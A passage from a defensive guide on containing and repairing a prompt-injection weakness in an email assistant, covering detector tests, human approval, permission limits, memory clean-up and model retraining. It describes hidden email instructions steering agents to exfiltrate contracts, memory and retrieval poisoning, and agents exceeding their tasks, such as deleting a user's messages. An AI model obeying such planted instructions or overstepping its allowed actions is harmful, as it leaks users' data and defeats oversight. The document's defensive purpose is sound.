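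| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA but caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo at the same false positive rate, so BIPIA results alone could mislead a buyer. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its high score on that test. PIGuard also gave the maximum attack score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on agent-style data, did best on both agent benchmarks but missed most of the BIPIA attacks.

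False positive rates were more consistent. A detector that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. A vendor can therefore learn something about false alarms from another agent's data, but has to measure detection on its own agent. The detection figures are likely to be optimistic, as Liu notes, because the attacks did not adapt to the detector.

The way an application passes text to a detector can also affect whether the detector catches an attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* ran Prompt Guard 2 on 19 bundles of files containing attacks, and it flagged none of them. It flagged all three plain jailbreak phrases in the same test, so a quick check with an obvious attack would have suggested that the filter was working. The test cut each bundle off at 512 tokens, which may have removed some of the malicious text. The email assistant's vendor should check whether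 its filter also cuts off input, since an attacker could put the instruction at the end of a long message.

Some filters reach a high detection rate by flagging nearly everything. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one detector caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Another wrongly flagged only 4.2% but caught just 8% of indirect injections, which arrive in outside data. A general language model used as the judge had the same trade-off. It caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on how its instructions were worded. With the instructions that produced the 93% rate, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one test set.

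Filters have particular difficulty with harmless text that resembles an attack. The detectors in *PIDS-Bench* had false positive rates from 15% to 47% on text about security topics. One filter in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) blocked 99 of 100 harmful prompts, but it also blocked roughly four in five of the difficult harmless ones.

Buyers often can't get comparable false positive rates for filters. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined six published systems and found a usable false positive rate for only three, each measured under different conditions. When a vendor claims "99% detection", a buyer should ask how much legitimate traffic the filter blocked at the same setting, and what kind of traffic it was.

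### False alarms at scale

Attacks are usually a tiny share of real traffic, so even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the email assistant processes 1,000,000 requests a day across all customers, and 100 of them are attacks. The filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate requests.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
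| Legitimate requests | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All requests | About 5,095 | About 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

About one flag in 54 is a real attack, and five attacks still get through each day. Raising the detection rate to 99% would stop four more attacks a day but hardly change the number of flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the flags to about 595, of which roughly one in six would be real. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly argues for judging detectors at low false positive rates, because most real traffic is harmless prompts.

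The harm from 5,000 false alarms depends on what the filter does with flagged emails. An employee loses a summary if the filter hides an email from the assistant, but the company may lose an order if the filter deletes it. If every flagged email went to a person instead, reviewers would see 53 harmless messages for each attack.

False alarms also accumulate when an agent performs several steps. If a task involves ten tool outputs, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the filter will interrupt about 5% of such tasks. Running several filters in a row has much the same effect.

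The 95% detection rate holds only if attackers keep sending the same mixture of attacks. If one attacker makes 20 attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. The attacker can also learn which wording works and reuse it, so the detection rate can fall sharply without any change to the filter.

### Managing a temporary filter

A filter lowers the attack success rate and gives developers time to build a more lasting fix. How much this helps depends on how much damage a single failure can do. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid filtering suits attacks that need a long series of successful exchanges, because the defender can respond before much harm occurs. A contract theft needs only one success, so the vendor shouldn't restore unrestricted sending just because a classifier catches 95% of test emails. The case for restoring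 sending is much stronger if the vendor enforces a strict recipient list and uses the classifier as an additional layer.

Filter results cannot show that the underlying weakness is gone. When the filter blocks an attack, the model never processes it, so the test does not show how the model would have responded. Developers should test a proposed repair to the model with the filter off, in an environment without real data, and then test the complete system with the filter on. Otherwise they could credit the repair with stopping attacks that the filter blocked.

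Every temporary filter should have an entry in the finding's record. For the email classifier, it might read:

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | A named engineer at the vendor |
| Action | Hide flagged mail from the assistant and leave it in the mailbox |
| False positive rate | 0.4% (20 of 5,000 legitimate emails from the past week) |
| Detection rate | 90% (180 of 200 variants not used in training) |
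| Expiry | 30 days after deployment, or at the next model change if sooner |
| If nobody renews it | Turn off automatic sending |

As with attack success rates, the record should include the counts behind the false positive rate. A filter with an actual false positive rate of 0.5% would produce, on average, only one false alarm in a sample of 200, too few to estimate the rate. The owner should measure the rate again when the traffic changes, for example when a customer starts using the assistant in another language.

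The expiry date applies to the team's approval of the filter. The filter shouldn't switch itself off on that date, since that could reopen the original attack route. The owner has to retest the filter and request a renewal, replace it with a better control, or return to the earlier containment measure. Once developers have repaired the weakness, they should either remove the filter or justify keeping it as a permanent layer. Five forgotten filters with separate false positive rates of 0.5% could together block nearly 2.5% of legitimate requests, and users couldn't tell which filter had blocked theirs.

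## Human review as an interim control

A team can have a person review items that a filter can't judge reliably. CoSAI lists human review, along with stricter content filters, among the temporary guardrails for containing an incident. Like a filter, a review step needs no change to the model, and it gives the email assistant's vendor another way to turn sending back on. The protection it gives depends on how many decisions reviewers have to make and what they can see when they make them.

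### Approval, inspection and sampling

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | What they can stop | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before an action | A proposed action, such as a message with its recipient and attachment | That action, before it has any effect | At once, because the action waits for an answer |
| Inspection of flagged items | An email, reply or action that a filter has flagged | The item, if the system holds it until someone decides | Minutes to hours, depending on the queue |
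| Sampling after the fact | Records of completed sessions | Only future harm, for example by having a feature switched off | Hours to days |

The user usually handles approval, while inspection needs a dedicated team. For the email assistant, that team should probably work for the customer, because the flagged items are the customer's confidential mail.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare attacks. If 100 of a day's 1,000,000 requests are attacks, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one or more of them. Sampling is more useful for checking the reviewers. A security analyst can re-examine 50 of last week's approvals without time pressure and count the mistakes.

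### Evidence on approval fatigue

Most of the data on approval comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer and may ask permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone prove little, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

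Planting a dangerous request is a better test of human review. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study that replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which checks commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that classifier, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers may do better on real projects. But fatigue can't fully explain the low refusal rate, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

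Developers' own accounts are less bleak. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approved by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

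People outside the software industry also often approve actions that go beyond the assigned task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which were oversteps of this kind. Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 oversteps (40%). A different group set standing rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 133 of the 199 oversteps they were asked about (67%). Some oversteps were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

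### Automation bias

Reviewers can also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and an employee who has approved weeks of harmless messages is in a similar position.

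The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. Most approval screens create this kind of extra work, since approving takes one click and checking takes several.

Studies don't always find automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, with weaker evidence where experts did realistic tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both a US Military Academy sample and a sample of the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. When a team inspects flagged items, the machine's advice is a warning, so rejecting correct advice could mean dismissing a real attack. Only about one flag in 54 is a real attack, which gives reviewers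 good reason to expect a false alarm every time.

### Designing the approval step

The simplest way to protect reviewers' attention is to ask them to approve fewer actions. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and searches without a check, along with edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and undo. A classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A company can divide actions similarly for human approval, asking reviewers only about those that are hard to undo or that reach someone outside the company. A sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, also reduces the need for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code automatically approves actions inside a sandbox.

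The application has to enforce the approval in code. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox.

Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

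Sometimes a reviewer can't judge an action even when shown exactly what it is. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only if they know the original restriction and where the file came from.

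Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
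| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. All four groups probably did better than they would at work, where unsafe requests are rare and people have less reason to look for them.

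The email assistant's approval screen should show the employee's original request, the full recipient address, the attachment, and any outside mail the assistant read beforehand. The application can't always identify which text led the model to act, but it can list what the model had read. The application should take these facts from its own logs, because a model under an attacker's influence could describe a theft as a routine reply. For much the same reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its classifier's input. The approval should cover only the exact message on the screen, so the application has to ask again if the recipient or attachment changes.

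If nobody answers an approval request, the action shouldn't go ahead. Otherwise, an attacker could send the malicious email on a Friday night and wait. Claude Code's auto mode prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. The email assistant could keep an unapproved message as a draft and cancel the request after a day. A flagged incoming email can stay hidden from the assistant.

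The plan also has to specify who may override a refusal. An employee who wants to send a refused message can write it by hand in the ordinary mail program. For a flagged email, a named security manager at the customer could overrule the reviewer and record the reason. Employees shouldn't be able to turn off the approval step, because many probably would. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

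### How many reviewers a company needs

The filter in the earlier example flags 5,095 items a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about 255 hours, which would require 32 people working eight-hour days, without allowing for breaks, holidays or mail that arrives at night. At the 33-second pace of the best-informed group in Hossain and colleagues' study, six people could review everything, but that group still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

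Many flagged emails would lead only to a summary. The workload falls sharply if people review only the cases where the assistant then tries to do something irreversible or external:

| Share of flagged items that need review | Items a day | Hours a day | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5,095 | 255 | 32 |
| 20% | 1,019 | 51 | 7 |
| 5% | 255 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8% | 41 | 2 | 1, part-time |

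The 0.8% is an estimate from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) of the share of irreversible actions in a sample of 998,481 tool calls, nearly half of which were for software engineering. An email assistant's share would probably be much higher, because sending messages is one of its main functions. The 5% and 20% are only illustrations. The vendor can measure its own share while the filter is in logging mode, and the filter can keep hiding the rest.

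Human review can let through more attacks than automatic blocking. The filter flags 95 of the day's 100 attacks. If reviewers wrongly released 24% of those, as in the best result above, about 23 would reach the assistant, in addition to the five the filter missed. The reviewers would also restore about 4,300 of the 5,000 flagged legitimate items. A company that already blocks everything its filter flags would be paying reviewers mainly to undo false alarms.

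### When review is worth relying on

Human review is most justified for rare actions that could do serious damage. A reviewer may have information that isn't available to any classifier, such as that the company has no supplier at a certain address. Delaying one payment by ten minutes also does little harm compared with losing the money.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its results favour automation. In an earlier test, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who automates approvals for his own coding but returns to manual review when Claude's work affects other teams. People also seem to engage more with larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission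 requests. However, users may have rejected many of those plans because they disliked them, not because the plans were dangerous.

The evidence mostly supports the view that routine approval becomes a formality for frequent, low-risk requests. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the work they were doing. Review that is only a formality can be worse than no review if it leads the company to believe a finding is under control.

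Experienced users often stop approving each step and watch the work instead. Anthropic found that they let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but interrupted it more often (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%). Watching can work well for code, where a developer can usually reverse a bad edit. It would do little to stop a contract theft, because the message would be sent before anyone could interrupt.

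Human review seems worth relying on when requests are infrequent, the reviewer knows the task well enough to recognise a wrong action, and the screen shows the action's full effect. If people have to approve something every few minutes, or can't judge what they are approving, the company should use a strict rule or leave the feature off.

### Approval for new outside recipients

The email assistant's vendor could restore sending and require approval only for messages to new outside recipients. If an employee's assistant sends 20 messages a day and one goes to a new outside address, the employee gets one approval request instead of 20.

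An address should count as new until the employee has written to it personally. Approving one message shouldn't make the address trusted, because an attacker could get a harmless reply approved and then use the next message to steal the contract. The vendor can also require approval when the assistant attaches a file the employee didn't ask for, to guard against a hijacked supplier account.

The vendor then has to test whether employees refuse malicious requests. With the customer's agreement, it can occasionally show them a realistic theft request that sends nothing if they approve it. If 45 of 50 employees refuse, the vendor can reasonably lower the severity rating. If only ten refuse, it should switch sending off again.

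The vendor can remove the approval step once a permanent permission change blocks the theft, for instance by preventing the assistant from sending anything in a session that has read outside mail. It should first confirm that the original attack and its variants fail with the approval step turned off. Keeping the step after that would create unnecessary requests, making employees more likely to approve the important ones without reading them.

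The vendor should make the approval step permanent if customers need the assistant to write to new outside recipients after reading outside mail. The vendor would then need a formal risk acceptance and would have to keep testing employees with planted requests. Until the vendor decides, the step needs an expiry date, as a temporary filter does.

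## The short-term window: repairing the system around the model

With the harmful path closed, the email assistant's vendor has up to about two months to build a version that can safely send mail again. It can't retrain the model, but it controls the permissions, code, stored data and system prompt around it. Before changing any of these, the vendor needs to know which of them allowed the contract to leak.

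### Tracing one failed interaction

Calling an incident "prompt injection" identifies the type of attack but doesn't explain why it succeeded. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, makes a similar point about investigations that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated". A poisoned dataset, a malicious prompt and a flawed system prompt can all produce the same bad answer, but each needs a different repair.

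*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include the training data, the system prompt and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. "Cognitive errors" are the agent's failures to notice, interpret or act on that information correctly, though the paper uses the term without assuming human-like thought.

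They apply this scheme to the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot. The surrounding code didn't filter the malicious email or stop the leak, and the email sat in an inbox that Copilot could read. The model either failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request or recognised the difference and complied anyway. Public information isn't enough to determine which, so investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the change history of Copilot's defences. The traces are imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

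The email assistant's vendor has its own logs, so it can work backwards from the outgoing message. It can then change one component at a time and repeat the attack in a test environment. The invented results below show how to read such a test.

| Change | Runs that sent the contract | What the result suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 of 50 | Baseline |
| Make the hidden instruction visible | 11 of 50 | Stripping hidden text won't be enough |
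| Update every library | 12 of 50 | A known library flaw is probably not the cause |
| Add a warning to the system prompt | 7 of 50 | The warning may help, but the drop could be chance |
| Use a different model | 3 of 50 | The model's training contributes |
| Block unknown recipients in the sending code | 0 of 50, with 13 attempts | Excessive permissions let the attack succeed |

The theft has at least two causes: the permissions and the model's behaviour. The vendor can fix the permissions itself and should report the behaviour to the model provider. It should also ask who approved a sending tool for sessions that read mail from strangers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points to aviation, where investigators study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure. If nobody reviews new tools before launch, the next one could have the same flaw.

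### Narrower permissions and short-lived credentials

Software outside the model needs to enforce permission limits, because an attacker who controls the model's choices can also make it ignore them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each of four models in two kinds of agent. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went and 79% against agents that planned first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable. Owiredu-Ashley found the opposite with different attacks, so a vendor can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

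Removing unnecessary tools is the simplest repair, but an attacker can still misuse the ones that remain. *ToolFence* (2026) describes "within-tool hijacking", in which the attacker chooses the argument that an allowed tool receives. The email assistant may need to send mail, but not to strangers, so its permissions have to cover recipients and attachments as well as the tool itself.

Strict rules can also block legitimate work. *NOMOS* (2026) tested Progent, a system that checks every tool call against written rules, on simulated banking tasks. Progent cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 16.7 percentage points, or about one task in six. *NOMOS* proposes a competing system, so the comparison isn't neutral. In the test, a language model wrote Progent's rules for each task. Developers writing rules for one application might do better, but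 before release they should measure how much legitimate work their rules block.

Credentials need similar limits. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires, then revoking or narrowing them when the task ends. The email assistant, for example, could receive a token that works for one message and expires after ten minutes.

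Giving credentials a short lifetime doesn't compensate for giving them broad access, because an attacker with an automated script can copy a lot of data in ten minutes. The Capital One attacker used temporary credentials, and CoSAI lists their excessive permissions among the causes of the breach.

### Separating instructions from outside text

Restricting what a tool can do still leaves outside text in the same input as the user's request. One repair is to split the application into two parts. The first reads outside text but has no tools that can cause harm, and the second can act but never receives that text.

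*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested this design on an open-source agent platform, using 649 email attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. Splitting the agent in two reduced the number of successful attacks to two (0.31%). Keeping one agent but converting the email into structured fields reduced it to 92 (14.18%). With both changes, none succeeded.

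These attacks were selected because they worked on a single agent, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who knows about the split and could try to hide an instruction in what the reading part passes on. The safest handover contains only values from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "delivery query", because a free-text summary could carry the hidden instruction.

Many tasks need more information than a fixed list can carry. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets the exploring agent send short hints to the acting agent and caps the total size of those hints. Raising the cap makes the system more useful but less secure. The design substantially reduced attack success in tests, but it has no formal guarantee. Designs with one usually require more rebuilding.

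### Cleaning up documents and memory

Permission changes don't remove malicious text that the application has already stored. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, models an agent that updates its memory after each session and consults it before the next. Text from one poisoned tool result can enter memory and return in later sessions without further action by the attacker. The memory system may also extract facts from that text or merge it with other records, so a search for the original wording can miss some poisoned records.

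A more reliable clean-up starts with the session that read the malicious text. The team lists every record written during or after that session, identifies those that drew on the text, and deletes them from the live store. It also marks the affected backups so that nobody restores them by mistake. Finally, it reruns the queries that previously retrieved the bad records and checks what reaches the model.

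CoSAI's memory playbook allows responders to delete or relabel malicious records, but marking a record as invalid may not be enough. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave memory systems an old policy marked as revoked and its replacement, then asked agents to make a decision. Two of the tested configurations, Graphiti's default setup and mem0 with its normal protection switched off, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first every time.

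| Defence | Unsafe actions in 1,620 trials |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that withholds revoked records | 0% |

Most of the revoked records were ordinary company policies, so the experiment doesn't directly measure an attack. The case closest to an attack was a revoked instruction to grant someone access, which agents followed in 115 of 180 trials. A team that needs to keep a malicious record as evidence should move it to a separate store that the agent can't search.

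Reviewers have to check the metadata of retrieved documents as well as the text. CoSAI describes Poison-RAG, a research attack that altered which items a recommendation system showed by changing only their tags. After correcting or deleting a document, the team rebuilds its index entries from the clean version.

Automatic memory repair is still experimental. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Li, Guo and Yu (2026) slightly disturb stored memories, look for unusual reactions and suppress the suspicious records. They report reducing attack success by more than 95% for one kind of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger. The method could help a team find records to inspect, but it doesn't delete the records it suppresses.

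The team also has to stop the same text from returning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing prompt-injection defences cover memory poisoning only partly. Storing and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. The email assistant could remember an employee's stated preferences and store nothing from outside mail, though it would then fail to retain some useful facts, such as a supplier's new delivery hours.

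### Patching a framework: Semantic Kernel

Some attacks that begin with prompt injection succeed because of an ordinary software bug. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two such bugs in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building AI agents. Both bugs could let an attacker who influenced the model's input run code on the computer that hosted the agent.

The first bug was in a search function that built program code from a value the model supplied. A list of forbidden terms was meant to keep that code safe, but Microsoft's researchers got around it. The second bug was a file-transfer function accidentally made available to the model, which could then specify where on the host computer to save a file.

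| | CVE-2026-26030 | CVE-2026-25592 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected | Python package before 1.39.4, if the agent uses the in-memory store's search filter with default settings | .NET development kit before 1.71.0 |
| Fixed in | 1.39.4 | 1.71.0 |
| Main repair | Permit only safe operations in a search filter | Remove the function from the model's tools and restrict where it can save files |
| Workaround before upgrading | Avoid the in-memory store in production | Check file paths against an approved list |

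The workarounds come from MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. OSV also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected by the second flaw, so Python users should upgrade to at least 1.39.4, which is outside the affected range for both flaws.

Microsoft told developers that they didn't need to rewrite their agents. The upgrade removes the specific flaw, and a team can confirm the installed version in minutes. The team should still test the agent's normal tasks, because a stricter search filter could reject a query that the old version accepted.

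Upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone exploited the flaw earlier. Microsoft advises teams to search for unexpected programs, network connections or files created by the agent's process between the day they deployed an affected version and the day they installed the fix. If they find any, they should treat the whole computer as potentially compromised and replace every credential the agent could reach.

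Teams also need a list of the libraries in each product and a way to receive advisories about them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gave the fixed version on 19 February, 77 days before Microsoft's detailed post in May. Inconsistent severity labels could have caused further delay. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* record gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.9 but rates it Important, while the May post calls both flaws critical.

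Flaws like Semantic Kernel's have appeared in other AI tools. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) describes a flaw in the Spring AI framework that let user-supplied text alter a database query. Versions 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 fix it. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building prototype agents.

None of these patches makes a model ignore hidden instructions. Microsoft attributes the Semantic Kernel flaws to the design of the agent and its tools, and advises developers to treat any tool input the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Upgrading therefore closes a finding about code execution but leaves open a finding that the model follows instructions in email.

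### Rewriting the system prompt

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes. This is a good repair when the prompt caused the failure, for example by telling the assistant to "carry out any requests in the user's mail", but it is much weaker as a barrier against attackers.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the extra instruction reduced unsafe actions by only about six percentage points overall, and the effect varied between models. GLM-5.2 took 60 unsafe actions in 180 trials with or without the instruction, while Gemma-3-27B-IT's count rose from 70 to 78 when the instruction was added. The retrieved text didn't show which policy was out of date, so the models lacked the information they needed to follow the instruction.

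Prompt changes can also affect unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot that directed it to give a specific response on one political topic. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. A prompt edit therefore needs a version number and a full set of tests, like any other software change.

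### The email assistant's repair

The vendor makes two changes to the email assistant. First, the code that sends email accepts only addresses the employee has personally written to before, and the same rule applies to copied recipients.

Second, the vendor splits the assistant so that outside mail can't trigger a tool. The reading part receives one email at a time, can't search the mailbox and has no tools. Its summary goes straight to the employee's screen. The acting part receives only instructions that the employee types. To attach a contract, the employee chooses it from a list shown by ordinary software. The acting part then receives an internal file number instead of the file name, because the name could contain a malicious instruction.

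"Outside mail" has to include attachments, calendar invitations and messages forwarded by a colleague. The two parts also can't share memory, because an instruction in Monday's email could then reach the acting part on Tuesday.

Each change covers a gap in the other. The recipient rule wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over a known supplier's account, but the split would keep that attacker's email away from the sending tool. If a coding error let outside text through the split, the recipient rule would still block new addresses.

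Employees can no longer ask the assistant to read a supplier's question and answer it in one step, and they have to write the first message to a new contact themselves. An attacker can still distort a summary and persuade the employee to send something by hand, so that weakness needs its own finding.

### Writing the repair ticket

The repair ticket turns this design into assigned work. CoSAI recommends giving every action item an owner and a deadline and keeping a record of each change. For the email assistant, the ticket might read:

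| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Cause | The assistant could send mail to any address while processing outside text |
| Change | Add the recipient rule; split reading from acting; stop storing outside text in memory |
| Owner | A named engineer at the vendor, with a different person approving release |
| Dependencies | Each customer's mail server must supply the addresses that an employee has written to |
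| Regression tests | The original attack and its variants; copied recipients; forwarded mail; a later session that could retrieve planted text; 200 ordinary tasks |
| Dates | Recipient rule by day 20, split by day 35, release by day 48 |
| Controls to lift | The block on sending, then the approval step for new recipients |
| Controls to keep | The blocks on outside images and calendar guests; the email classifier, until its next review |

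The cause should be something the owner can change. "The model is vulnerable to injection" would leave the vendor's engineer waiting for the model provider, so that problem gets a separate ticket with its own owner and dates. Dependencies need dates too. If the customer's address list won't be ready until day 40, the vendor should know that before promising the recipient rule by day 20.

Regression tests check that a change fixes the fault without breaking something else. The vendor should run the attacks with the classifier and the approval step turned off, then on the complete system. After release, the vendor runs the tests again whenever the model, prompt, tools or libraries change.

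Once the repair has passed, the vendor restores sending for a small group of users and keeps the approval step at first. If the logs show no message to an unapproved address, the vendor can remove that step and restore sending for everyone. Outside images stay blocked because neither change prevents the reading part from putting an employee's information into an image address.

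## The long-term window: changing the model or the architecture

By day 48 the email assistant can send mail again, but hidden text in a stranger's message can still distort a summary. The assistant also can no longer read a supplier's question and answer it in one step. Only the model provider can train the model to resist hidden text. The vendor could restore one-step replies itself, but it would need an architecture that stops an email's author from choosing what the assistant does. Either job is likely to take months.

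### Why a model repair takes so long

A provider has to gather training data, retrain the model, evaluate it and move customers to the new version. The data must pair each attack with the right response and include harmless requests that look like attacks, or the model may learn to refuse both. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that full alignment training used roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. A repair for one weakness should need far less data.

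Evaluation is slow because the same weights produce every answer. Training a model to ignore commands in emails could also make it ignore a legitimate instruction in a spreadsheet, so the provider has to test much more than email. Even broad testing can miss serious problems. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It also could not identify a single root cause, which makes it harder to know what to retrain.

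After the release, each customer building on the model has to rerun its tests, because prompts and filters tuned to the old model may work differently with the new one. The vulnerable version stays in use until the last customer switches or the provider retires it. A plan therefore needs separate dates for the release and for the customer's switch. Providers also have good reason to combine many repairs in one release, since every release requires another round of testing and switching.

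### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model, write a better response to each successful attack, and train the model to produce it instead. For the email assistant, one training example might pair the malicious delivery query with two responses, a plain summary and a call to the send tool. Training makes the summary more likely and the call less likely. The developers then attack the new version and repeat the process with any attacks that still work.

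They should measure success on attacks that they kept out of the training data. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the remaining gap a repair closes:

Share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model resisted 60% of injections before training and 90% afterwards, the repair closed 75% of the gap to full resistance. When there are several tests, the researchers take the geometric mean of these shares, so a repair that achieves nothing on one test scores zero overall. They use several tests because methods optimised against a single test did not generalise. A vendor reporting a weakness should therefore send the provider many variants of the attack along with the original email.

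Attackers can still find wordings that adversarial training didn't cover. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as a heuristic that provides no guarantees. The paper compares the problem to image recognition, where researchers have tried for over a decade to stop inputs designed to fool a model and still haven't succeeded.

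Training can also damage useful behaviour. Chen and colleagues reject a repair if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on a test of maths, general knowledge or instruction-following falls entirely below the original score. That rule catches only clear losses. On a 200-question test, a repair could lower a model's score from 70% to 64% and still pass. A repair can also make a different failure worse, so the provider has to retest for the other known failures.

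### Training a model to rank its sources

A provider can label each part of the model's input as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or an outside document, and train the model to follow the higher-ranking source when two conflict. In a typical training example, the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward a contract, and the training rewards the model for writing the summary without forwarding the contract.

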